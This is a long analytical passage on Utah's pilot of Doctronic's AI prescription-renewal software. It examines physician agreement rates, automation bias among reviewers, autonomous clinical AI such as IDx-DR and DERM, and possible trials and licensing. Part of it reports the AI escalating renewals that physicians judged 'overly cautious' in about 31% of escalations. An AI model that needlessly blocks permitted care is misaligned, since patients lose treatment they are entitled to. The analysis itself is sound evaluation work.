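In the study, 53% of patients had at least two chronic conditions, but Hayat and colleagues scored only how the software handled the new complaint. They didn't test the renewal workflow, so their results don't show how often the software would renew a drug that the patient should stop taking.

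### The first five months of renewals

The state's data sheet of May 2026 is much more relevant, because it covers actual renewal requests in Utah. Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. A physician reviewed each recommended renewal and agreed with 91% of them. When the first physician didn't agree, a second one reviewed the case. At least one physician agreed with the AI in 97% of the recommended renewals, according to Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the data sheet.

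For the escalated cases, physicians agreed 69% of the time that they needed more information before renewing. They called the other 31% overly cautious. Out of every 100 requests, that works out roughly as follows:

| What the AI did | What physicians thought | Requests per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | The first physician agreed | 65.5 |
| Recommended renewal | Only the second physician agreed | 4.3 |
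| Recommended renewal | Neither physician agreed | 2.2 |
| Escalated | The escalation was appropriate | 19.3 |
| Escalated | The escalation was overly cautious | 8.7 |

(The last two rows assume that the 69% and 31% apply to every escalation. Fierce Healthcare ties the 69% to "clinical escalations", which may leave some out.)

So in six or seven of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewal and the first physician didn't endorse it. According to TechTarget, the physicians in these cases wanted more information, such as laboratory results, so the renewals may not have been dangerous. But removing the physician also removes the request for that information. At the same rates, 10,000 requests without prior review would include about 650 renewals that a physician would have held back for more information.

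Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. The available risk ratings are still those Doctronic supplied for the pilot's first three months, and none is above "minor-to-moderate risk". Doctronic used a published risk framework, but the update from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy doesn't give the number of cases in each grade or describe those in the highest grade. An outside doctor therefore can't check whether "minor-to-moderate" was a fair description of, say, a missing kidney test.

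### 85%, 91% or 97%?

Doctronic's 91% would miss the pass marks for both Legion (98%, then 99%) and Nolla (95%), but its 97% would meet Nolla's. Whether its AI looks good enough for acne creams therefore depends on which figure one uses.

The 97% figure is biased upward because a second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first disagreed with the AI. That review could raise the score but not lower it.

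Of every 100 renewals the AI recommended, the first physician held back nine, and the second physician also held back three of those. If the second physician had reviewed all 100 and been just as strict, holding back nine in total, six of those would have been renewals the first physician approved. Both physicians would then have endorsed only about 85 of the 100.

On those assumptions, the same AI scores 85% if both physicians must agree with it, 91% if one physician decides, and 97% if agreement from either is enough. The Office says Nolla's pilot uses two physicians per patient, so its 95% pass mark could be demanding or easy depending on which rule applies.

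The calculation also gives some support to the State of Utah's claim that reviewers agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. The two physicians would have given the same answer in 88 of 100 cases (85 joint approvals and three joint refusals), close to the AI's 91%. Because doctors differ about renewals, a pass mark of 99% may partly measure whether a company's reviewers happen to think alike.

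High agreement is also easier to reach when nearly every request deserves a yes. If "overly cautious" means that the physician would have renewed, the first physicians in Doctronic's pilot would have approved about 74 of every 100 requests. A program that approved everything, with no medical knowledge at all, would have agreed with them 74% of the time. Doctronic's AI agreed with them about 85% of the time across approvals and escalations together. (It's a coincidence that this matches the 85% above.)

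Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.85, and p_e is the agreement expected if the AI and the physicians each approved requests at their usual rates regardless of the patient, which is 0.72 × 0.74 + 0.28 × 0.26, or about 0.61. Kappa is also about 0.61, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The AI was clearly responding to differences between patients, but a kappa of 0.61 is less impressive than 91%.

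The problem gets worse when patients are more stable. If a pilot enrols only stable patients and doctors would approve 99% of their requests, a program that approves everything has an 89% chance of passing Legion's first mark. It would also approve every request a doctor should refuse, so a separate test on such requests would expose it immediately.

### What an endorsement can miss

Fierce Healthcare reported that the physicians behind the May figures worked for Doctronic. The company needs high agreement to reduce review, so its doctors aren't neutral judges, even if they are honest. But they held back 9% of the recommended renewals, which is some evidence that they weren't approving everything automatically. Doctronic's interest could also have influenced their judgment that 31% of escalations were overly cautious, since that finding supports letting the AI approve more.

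The reviewers also knew what the AI had decided, because under the signed agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the physician reviews a prescription that is ready to go to the pharmacy. Automation bias may then lead physicians to agree with decisions they would not have made independently.

A more basic limit is that physicians judged the renewals on the information the AI had gathered. Suppose a patient on metformin has developed kidney disease and doesn't know it. If the AI doesn't find out, a physician who reads its record of the conversation won't either. Both approve the renewal, and the pilot records a success. If 10 patients in 1,000 had an undetected problem like this, all 10 renewals would count as correct decisions in the agreement rate. In the sore-throat case, by contrast, the clinician spoke to the patient and learned about the daughter.

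Under the agreement, physicians are supposed to assess the AI's renewal decision as well as the accuracy of its history-taking, its screening for drug interactions and the quality of its symptom questions. These assessments could reveal that the AI missed a question even where the physician endorsed the renewal. The headline percentages reported in May cover only the renewal decision.

Finally, a wrong approval can put a patient in hospital. After a needless escalation, the company arranges a telehealth appointment, which takes up the patient's time and may interrupt treatment if it comes too late. Doctronic's agreement sensibly requires separate rates of agreement with physicians for requests the AI accepts and those it denies, because a combined rate would not distinguish between these errors. The Office has said that it welcomes overcaution in a new system and that "we aren't rushing"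 to reduce it.

### Aren't doctors the standard of care?

Supporters of the pilot can reply that the law uses doctors as the standard. In a malpractice case, a court generally asks what a reasonably careful clinician would have done in the same situation, and usually relies on other clinicians to explain it. Doctronic reasons similarly in its proposal, where it promises to compare the AI with "physician decision-making patterns". Medical questions also often have no clear right answer, which is why Hayat and colleagues chose to measure agreement.

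This is a good reason to ask doctors, but the legal standard covers more than the final decision. A doctor who renews a blood thinner without getting a test that ordinary care requires may be negligent, even if a colleague reading the same incomplete record would have approved the renewal. Courts also look at the care of the individual patient, so a doctor can't defend one careless prescription by showing that colleagues endorsed 97% of the others.

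Doctronic's founders wrote in a blog post, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*, that the question is whether AI is safer than what patients have now. That is a reasonable question, but agreement rates don't measure relative safety. An AI that matched doctors perfectly would repeat their mistakes and be no safer than they are, while correcting those mistakes would lower its agreement rate.

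Hayat and colleagues describe a study in which an AI often disagreed with clinicians but may have made better recommendations. The study covered 461 virtual urgent-care visits at Cedars-Sinai, a health system in Los Angeles, and used an AI made by K Health. The AI's recommendations matched the clinicians' in only 56.8% of cases, so it would have failed a test that required 95% agreement. Yet expert reviewers rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77.1% of cases, compared with 67.1% for the clinicians' recommendations.

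So an AI's rate of agreement with doctors doesn't prove that it is safe or dangerous. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Politico that the company's AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor". Neither the urgent-care study nor the May figures could support that claim, because both use doctors as the standard.

### Better ways to review the AI

The easiest improvement would be to hide the AI's recommendation until the physician has recorded a decision. This would add little work, because a physician already has to read every case during prior review. It would reduce the recommendation's influence on the physician, who would still depend on the AI's record of the conversation.

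To find what the AI failed to ask, some physicians would have to interview patients afresh, by phone and with the medical chart open. Hayat and colleagues recommend a version of this for future studies, in which clinicians work without the AI's note. Interviewing all 250 patients again would be expensive, but the state could pick 50 at random. If the new interviews found a serious problem in even two or three of them, the agreement rate on the other 200 would be much less reassuring.

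Using independent physicians would address the conflict of interest. The Office could choose them and charge the company for their time. Three doctors per case would give a majority verdict and show how often doctors disagree with each other. At the May disagreement rate, 250 recommended renewals would include about 23 disputed cases, and the panel could read just those and a random 50 of the undisputed ones. Including undisputed cases means the review could lower the score as well as raise it.

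The state could also weight mistakes by severity. Suppose one AI makes 30 mistakes in 1,000 requests, all needless escalations. A second makes only five, but each is a renewal of apixaban for a patient who has reported bleeding. If reviewers catch every mistake, agreement is 97% for the first AI and 99.5% for the second, so Legion's pass marks would favour the second, more dangerous one. With a weight of 1 for a needless escalation and 100 for a renewal that could cause a serious bleed, the first AI scores 30 and the second scores 500. People will argue about the weights, so the state should fix them before it sees the results, and somebody outside the company should grade the mistakes.

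Testers can plant cases whose right answers they already know, so a doctor does not have to judge each of the software's answers. An invented patient might have poor kidney function and mention it only if the software asks about recent tests. The state could reuse the same invented patients after each software update.

Researchers already build tests along these lines. *Doctorina MedBench* (2026) uses simulated patients, and the AI has to draw out missing facts through conversation. Topol's *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* describes RxQA, 600 questions about medicines that draw on pharmacists and US and UK formularies. On the harder questions, Google's research system AMIE scored 58% and primary care doctors 48%, even though the doctors could look things up. This is another reason to be wary of treating a doctor's endorsement as the right answer.

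Doctorina MedBench's developers warn against using it to justify autonomous use or to replace studies of real patients. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a commentary in *Nature Medicine*, similarly cautions that although AI now matches or beats doctors on some reasoning tasks, most of the studies showing this use written or simulated cases and don't establish safety in real care.

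The state could also test the physicians by planting faulty renewals in their queue and blocking them from reaching a pharmacy. If physicians caught 60% of the planted mistakes and reported mistakes in 3% of real renewals, the true rate would be about 5% (0.03 ÷ 0.6), assuming that real mistakes are about as hard to spot and that physicians raise few false alarms.

### The independent review

The Office has started an independent review of Doctronic's results, according to Fierce Healthcare. The State of Utah's slides for the medical board list both an independent third-party evaluation and third-party validation of the data that Doctronic reports. Validation might only confirm that physicians endorsed 91% of the recommended renewals, whereas an evaluation could have new physicians judge the cases themselves.

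No results from either appear to be public. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) was still citing the 91% and 97% figures from May on 12 October 2026. The Office hasn't said publicly whether the new reviewers will see the AI's answer first, or whether they will have medical records that the AI lacked. If the reviewers only check Doctronic's arithmetic, the 91% figure will still be based on the opinions of the company's own doctors about records that its software collected.

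## What trials have shown about clinical AI acting without a doctor

Before Utah, regulators in the United States and Europe had authorised a few AI systems to clear patients without a doctor, outside any sandbox. Researchers could check those systems against biopsy results or other evidence stronger than a doctor's opinion of the AI's own notes. Utah has published no such check for prescription renewals.

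### Diabetic eye screening

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, and treatment works best when it starts early. But fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore (*Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*), analyses four photographs that staff take in a primary care office. It either refers the patient to an eye specialist or reports that it found no more than mild disease.

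In April 2018 IDx-DR became the first diagnostic AI in any field of medicine that the FDA authorised to work without a clinician interpreting the result. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, describe the trial behind that decision, which enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. The company paid for the trial but gave up much of its control over it:

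- An outside firm locked the software before the first patient enrolled, and kept the company away from both the software and the results until the end.
- Office staff who had never photographed an eye took the AI's pictures after four hours of training.
- Certified photographers then took a separate set of images covering more than twice as much of the retina, plus a scan of its thickness.
- Three expert readers graded the separate photographs by majority vote, without knowing the AI's answer.

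The FDA advised on the design and the targets. Abràmoff and colleagues give a target of 85% for sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the AI flags. The formal test was easier to pass, because the data only had to rule out a true sensitivity below 75%. For specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom the AI clears, the target was 82.5% and the data had to rule out a true value below 77.5%.

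Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had the disease. The AI flagged 173 of them and missed 25. After a statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2%, with a confidence interval from 81.8% to 91.2%, and specificity was 90.7%. The trial therefore ruled out a true sensitivity as low as 75%, but didn't prove that it was above 85%. The AI flagged all 16 patients with the most advanced form of the disease.

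Forty people had no complete grading from the expert readers. Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated the results as if the AI had been wrong about all of them, and sensitivity fell to 80.7%, which still met the trial's threshold. Utah could ask for the same calculation when a company can't find out what happened to some of its patients.

A nearly identical version of the software had scored 97% in an earlier laboratory study. That score was higher partly because the laboratory's experts graded the same photographs as the AI, so neither could detect swelling that the photographs didn't show. Doctronic's agreement rate could also fall if someone compared the AI with a fuller source than its own record of the conversation.

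Developers have kept running trials of this kind. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of a rival system, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients. The makers of LumineticsCore ran a new study when they adapted their system to a cheaper handheld camera. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes that study, which took place at eight primary care sites and had targets registered in advance. But Doctronic can adjust how readily its software approves renewals, and its signed agreement requires no comparable retest.

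*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that the EyeArt system caught 95.7% of the cases that needed referral in 30,405 consecutive routine screening episodes in England. The review also describes ACCESS, a randomised trial in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. This is a clear gain in access, but the trial's headline result doesn't show whether it saved anyone's sight.

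LumineticsCore's manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have used the system. The manufacturer also accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability.

### Skin cancer triage in the NHS

DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, analyses magnified photographs of moles and other skin lesions. Hospitals use it for patients whose GPs have referred them urgently for suspected cancer. If DERM labels a lesion benign, the hospital can discharge the patient from the urgent pathway without a dermatologist reviewing the case. Dermatologists review all other cases.

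DERM worked under human review for years before hospitals let it discharge patients alone. Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2023) followed two versions of DERM at two NHS trusts in 2021 and 2022 (*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*). The company had set its sensitivity targets in advance, at 95% for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma and 90% for less dangerous growths. Within 48 hours, a dermatologist working with the company reviewed every case that DERM had marked for discharge.

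The dermatologists overturned 583 of the older version's 1,561 discharges, and 12 of those patients had skin cancer. They overturned 734 of the newer version's 1,783 discharges, but hospital follow-up found no cancer in those cases. The newer version's agreement rate was only 59%, far below any pass mark in Utah, so that rate alone would have made a fairly safe system look unsafe.

Nobody biopsied the lesions that both DERM and the dermatologist considered benign, so a cancer that both missed would come to light only if the patient came back. The study also had confirmed outcomes for only 8,571 lesions, although the two trusts saw 14,500 cases. Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) criticised the study in a commentary with the same title. In their *Response*, the developers conceded that the critics were partly right about missing patients, but argued that this didn't substantially undermine the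 results. They added that a later quarterly check of about 30,000 lesions still met the targets.

In early 2025 DERM received European certification to make autonomous decisions, with a CE mark in Class III, the category for the highest-risk devices. Skin Analytics' *DERM makes medical history* advertises 99.8% accuracy in ruling out cancer. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because only about 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, so a program that ruled out cancer in every patient would be right about 94% of the time.

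Certification allowed hospitals to use DERM alone but didn't oblige the NHS to pay for it. Whether it paid depended largely on the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technology. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) compared DERM with dermatologists. In one study, DERM caught 94% of cancers and dermatologists working from photographs caught 97%. In another, DERM caught 96% and a dermatologist who saw patients in person caught 93.8%. Neither study tested whether the two were equivalent, so NICE could say only that it had no evidence DERM was less sensitive.

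NICE's advisers also estimated how many more cancers a human reviewer would catch. If DERM alone catches 95% of cancers, a second read by a clinician might raise that to about 98%. Since 1,000 urgent referrals include about 60 cancers, dropping the second read would miss roughly two more cancers per 1,000 referrals. But autonomous use could halve the number of eligible cases that reach a dermatologist on the urgent pathway. People can use these estimates to judge whether autonomous use is worthwhile, though they may reasonably disagree. Utah has published no equivalent estimate for renewals.

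NICE approved DERM for three years, on conditions:

- Skin Analytics must collect data comparing services that use DERM with services that don't, or the same service before and after it starts. NICE checks progress every year.
- A clinician must still review every case in people with black or brown skin, because the studies included so few of them.
- Hospitals must monitor DERM's accuracy regularly.

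NICE can withdraw its approval if the data arrive late or look unlikely to fill the gaps, according to its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025). NICE had not changed the recommendations when it last reviewed the page in March 2026.

Like Doctronic's rule about medication groups, the condition on skin colour keeps human review where there is too little evidence to drop it. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* suggests that a new site start with a second read and move to autonomous use once there is "local confidence", a vaguer and much looser standard than Legion's or Nolla's pass marks in Utah.

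*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) examined the first 1,230 lesions that the AI system DERM assessed at a hospital in north-west England. Among the lesions that went to biopsy, DERM had flagged 95.3% of the cancers. But when dermatologists reviewed 311 cases that DERM had diagnosed, they found four cancers it had classified as benign. Earnshaw and colleagues concluded that ending human review may be premature.

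The other study, reported in HealthDay's *EADV* (2026), followed 8,391 patients managed with an autonomous skin-cancer AI at two hospitals. The AI discharged about a third of them on its own, or somewhat fewer after exclusions. The researchers called missed cancers rare and found no adverse outcomes during follow-up. HealthDay doesn't report the number of missed cancers or the length of follow-up, and both matter because a missed skin cancer may take months to become apparent.

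The NHS is expanding autonomous use anyway. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* that DERM went live across 18 trusts in south-east England in October 2026. *NHS England South East Rolls Out Skin Analytics' AI Skin Cancer Checks* (2026), a company press release, says the rollout gives another nine million people access. Skin Analytics (2026) has also obtained certification for a version that uses an ordinary smartphone without the magnifying lens. The NHS studies used the lens, so their results may not apply to this version.

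### Why a prescription is harder to test than a picture

Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, took a similar approach to chest X-rays. Its ChestLink software, which gained European certification in 2022, reports an X-ray without a radiologist only if it finds nothing abnormal. A radiologist reports the rest. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, Li, Williams and colleagues (2023) cite the approval of autonomous X-ray software as a sign that devices without human oversight were already on the European market.

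These systems use one or a few images to answer what is effectively a yes-or-no question. Researchers can then get a better answer from a biopsy, a wider photograph or a panel of experts, and can measure how often the AI misses disease without waiting years to see who falls ill.

Renewals have no such reference standard, because doctors disagree about them and the relevant facts may be missing from the conversation. The harm from a bad renewal may also appear weeks later, at a hospital where the staff have never heard of Doctronic.

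Even so, the two tasks are similar. DERM acts alone when it classifies a lesion as harmless and passes the rest to a dermatologist. Doctronic's software would likewise act alone when it classifies a renewal as suitable and escalate the rest. Approving an unsuitable renewal would be the equivalent of missing a cancer, so the most useful safety figure would be the share of unsuitable requests that the software escalates. To measure that, someone would first have to establish which requests were unsuitable.

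### Conversational AI, in simulations and with real patients

AI that reasons through a whole case has recently produced impressive results. Microsoft announced the best-known result on 22 October 2026 in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Its system, MAI-DxO, starts with a short description of a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before settling on a diagnosis. The table compares its results with those of other leading studies.

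| Study | Cases | AI | Doctors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, difficult cases | 304 published cases, simulated in text | 83.2% correct | 36.1% | IBTimes UK |
| Microsoft, emergency cases | 325 hospital records, simulated in text | 80.3% correct | 46.8% | IBTimes UK |
| Google, long-term care | 100 scenarios with actors over several visits | 95% of first-visit plans appropriate | 72% | *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* |
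| AI agent using electronic records | 311 emergency records, simulated | 87.8% correct | 78.1% | *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* |
| OpenAI's o1, emergency triage | 76 real patients' records, reviewed afterwards | 67.1% exact or close | 55.3% | *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* |

The Microsoft figures come from IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. The doctors in Microsoft's study could use reference materials but worked alone, whereas specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard. Most of the AI's advantage came from the underlying model. GPT-5 with a short prompt scored 78.9% on the difficult cases, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. Microsoft's added layer raised this by about four points and cut the estimated cost of tests.

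Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) explains that the program playing the patient in the simulation could make up answers to questions the record didn't cover. When clinicians checked 71 of the emergency records, they corrected the official diagnosis in 13.

The o1 study came closest to ordinary practice because it used the records of patients treated at a Boston emergency department. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes one case in which the model correctly identified a patient's history of lupus as the likely cause of the symptoms. But the patients had already received their care, so a wrong answer couldn't hurt them.

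Google's study is the most relevant to renewals because its AI managed illness over several visits and used clinical guidelines and drug formularies. However, the patients were actors who knew the details of their cases, and neither the AI nor the doctors had to search a messy medical chart. Together, these studies make it quite plausible that AI can reason about a renewal at least as well as a doctor with the same information. They provide much less evidence about what happens when the information is wrong or missing.

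Microsoft's next study should help because it will test the AI on real patients. Consenting patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston will talk to the system alongside their normal treatment, and researchers will compare its recommendations with those of independent doctors. However, doctors will still be in charge of the patients' care.

### A trial that would settle the renewal question

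The most direct trial would randomly assign patients requesting a prescription renewal to one of three groups: the AI alone, the AI with a doctor reviewing its decision before it takes effect, or an ordinary clinic. Comparing the two AI groups would show what prior review adds, and Doctronic could do this within its own service. Comparing them with the clinic group would show whether patients are better off than they are now.

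The main outcome could be the share of patients who receive an unsuitable renewal. Independent doctors and pharmacists would judge each renewal from full records, test results and a new interview, without knowing which group the patient was in. The trial should also count days without medicine, because an AI that refused everyone would never issue an unsuitable renewal. It would track emergency visits and hospital admissions over the next 90 days to see whether the mistakes hurt anyone.

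If 3% of renewals were unsuitable under prior review (an assumed figure) and the state would accept an increase of at most one percentage point, each group would need about 3,600 patients. A trial of that size is large but realistic for a company that hoped to serve tens of thousands of people in a year. It would still be too small to rule out a rise in very rare injuries, and patients on blood thinners would need a separate analysis.

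A committee independent of both the company and the Office should be able to stop the trial. It might pause the AI-alone group after any death or serious injury it traced to an unsuitable renewal, and check the overall results at two planned points. It could end the trial early for evidence of harm, but not for good results. The software would stay locked throughout, as IDx-DR did.

Researchers could protect the AI-alone group by having a doctor check each renewal within a day and call the patient about any dangerous mistake. They could still count the mistakes, but could no longer measure how much harm such mistakes cause when nobody intervenes. For the first trial, protecting patients seems worth losing that information.

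### Trial first, or learn along the way?

One argument for requiring a trial first is that such trials are feasible. IDx-DR's trial enrolled its patients in about seven months and exposed a drop in sensitivity that the laboratory study had missed. A company also has less reason to pay for a demanding trial once it has permission to operate. In July 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Doctronic, which had been serving patients for months, planned to publish peer-reviewed studies later in the year. Its main earlier evidence was the study of 500 urgent-care visits.

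The first argument for staged deployment is that delaying AI may leave patients waiting longer. According to NHS England, 120,000 people in England with suspected skin cancer were not told whether they had cancer within the 28-day standard in 2023–24. NICE at first recommended only more research on DERM, but changed its recommendation after a detailed review. Software also improves quickly, so a long trial may test a version that nobody uses any more. And some harms are so rare that only widespread use would reveal them.

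These are good arguments for staged deployment as NICE designed it. DERM already had certification, years of results under human review and published comparisons with dermatologists, and NICE still required more comparative data. Utah has copied the stages but left out the comparison group. It could easily add one by randomly assigning some patients to keep prior review when the rest of their medication group moves on. If the Office is going to reduce review anyway, it would learn far more this way than by moving everyone at once.

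### Licensing AI like a doctor

Some researchers think that neither device trials nor sandboxes suit an AI that can do many medical tasks. Oscar Freyer and colleagues argue that sandboxes take too much of regulators' time to work at scale (TU Dresden, *Autonomous AI agents in healthcare*, 2025). In the medium term, they favour voluntary approval routes that rely on data collected continuously during real use. In the long term, they suggest treating AI agents somewhat like trainee doctors, who gain independence only after showing that they can work safely.

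Bressman, who wants AI prescribers to meet standards like those for human doctors, compares the present situation to the early twentieth century, before medical schools and licensing boards had agreed on national benchmarks. The Cicero Institute wrote the template for several state licensing bills. Its health policy director, Adam Meier, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that resistance to AI prescribing stems mainly from doctors' economic fears. Doctors may well have those fears, but Meier's explanation doesn't address Bressman's point, since Bressman doesn't oppose AI prescribing.

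A licence would fit the breadth of the work better than a separate approval for every drug or disease, and a board could suspend it. It is difficult to decide what test the AI should have to pass. An exam works for doctors partly because someone who can answer hard questions about kidney disease has usually learned to check a patient's kidney tests. The same may not be true of AI systems. In NOHARM, a test of 31 language models on 100 real consultation cases, models' advice carried a risk of severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* notes that safety on this test was only moderately correlated with scores on tests of medical knowledge.

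Licensing would also have to account for updates, because a company can replace its model for every patient overnight, while a doctor changes little from one month to the next. A licence for AI would therefore need to cover a particular version or require a retest after each significant change. Penalties would have to fall on the company, because a program has no livelihood to lose if it is suspended.

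## Whether human reviewers catch the AI's errors

Until a trial or a licensing test shows that an AI can renew prescriptions safely by itself, patients in Utah rely on the physician who reviews each renewal. The more of the AI's mistakes the physician catches, the more protection patients lose when that review ends. Utah has not published how many mistakes its reviewing physicians catch. Experiments on clinicians doing other tasks suggest that they could catch anywhere from most of them to very few.

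### How a reviewer misses a mistake

Suppose the AI recommends renewing apixaban, a blood thinner, for a patient who has started taking aspirin every day for her back. Taking both drugs raises her risk of bleeding. She told the software about the aspirin, so it appears in the record that the physician reads, but the physician could still approve the renewal.

One reason reviewers miss the AI's errors is automation bias. The physician sees the recommendation, assumes the software has already considered the aspirin, and skims the rest. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises the standard account, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of automated systems in aviation, medicine and the military. They argued that people rely on automated advice and fail to check it because of how they divide limited attention. If they are right, telling doctors to be more careful will have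 only a limited effect.

Reviewers can reasonably pay less attention after a long run of correct cases. If one renewal in 200 contains a harmful mistake and a physician reads 40 a day, she will see about one such mistake in a five-day week. The other 199 give her good reason to expect that the next one will be fine.

Time pressure may affect the size of reviewers' mistakes more than their frequency. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts used an AI to help estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgment about whether the percentage was above 25%. That rate stayed about the same under time pressure, but the experts' estimates seemed to be further from the true percentage.

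Finally, if the patient never mentioned the aspirin, even a careful physician has nothing to notice. The quality of the information can greatly affect the AI's accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes a small ultrasound experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients, and the AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator.

### Experiments with wrong AI advice

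The most striking experiment concerns mammograms. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score on the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. They made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists scored correctly:

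| Radiologists | When the suggestion was correct | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Missing information can't explain the drop, because the radiologists had the scan in front of them. It's less clear how well the figures apply to real work. No patient could be hurt, which may have made the radiologists less careful. But they saw a wrong suggestion in 30% of the later cases, which should have made them more suspicious than a doctor who sees one in every 200 cases.

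Checking a renewal is perhaps more like checking text that an AI has drafted. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave primary care doctors AI-written replies to patients' messages, some of which contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to Epocrates, a medical reference service, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty messages on average. So in roughly a quarter of the faulty messages, the doctor edited the draft but left the error in.

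*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Overall, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the AI's help. But in 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

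Those numbers are small, but the gap is very large. The result also weakens the case for the popular safeguard of making doctors record their own decision before they see the AI's, because these physicians did that and still gave up correct answers. In a renewal pilot, a note that cites a clinical guideline might reassure a physician in the same way, even if the guideline doesn't fit the patient.

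Some reviewers do much better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists read cases with and without an AI. Under the trial's strict definition of harm, pathologists adopted a wrong AI answer in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. For judging review, the relevant figure is the 10% rate among the 120 observations in which the AI was wrong.

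Most other results fall in between. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of cases in which software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from heart tracings. Clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the mistake led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study with mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported trusting them less than the correct ones.

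The pathologists could examine the tissue themselves, whereas Doctronic's physicians mostly see what the software has collected. The physicians could therefore catch errors at a rate closer to that of the doctors checking messages, although nobody has tested this.

### When the AI does better alone

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar about a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them on a standard measure, yet seeing its output didn't improve the radiologists' average accuracy. Rajpurkar's team attributed this to "automation neglect", or giving the AI too little weight.

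Trials of chatbots have produced similar results. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

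Doctors did better in later trials. In one, physicians who used GPT-4 to decide how to manage patients scored higher than physicians without it, but took longer. In another, reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), diagnosis improved whether the AI gave its opinion before the doctor or after. But *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, so AI working alone probably compares even better now.

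This evidence gives some support to removing the doctor's oversight, but it doesn't directly address the safety of renewals. The trials scored doctors' reasoning about cases where somebody had already written down the relevant facts, and didn't test whether a doctor would stop a dangerous order. An AI could easily beat doctors on average and still occasionally make a mistake that almost any doctor would notice.

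### What the AI Airlock found

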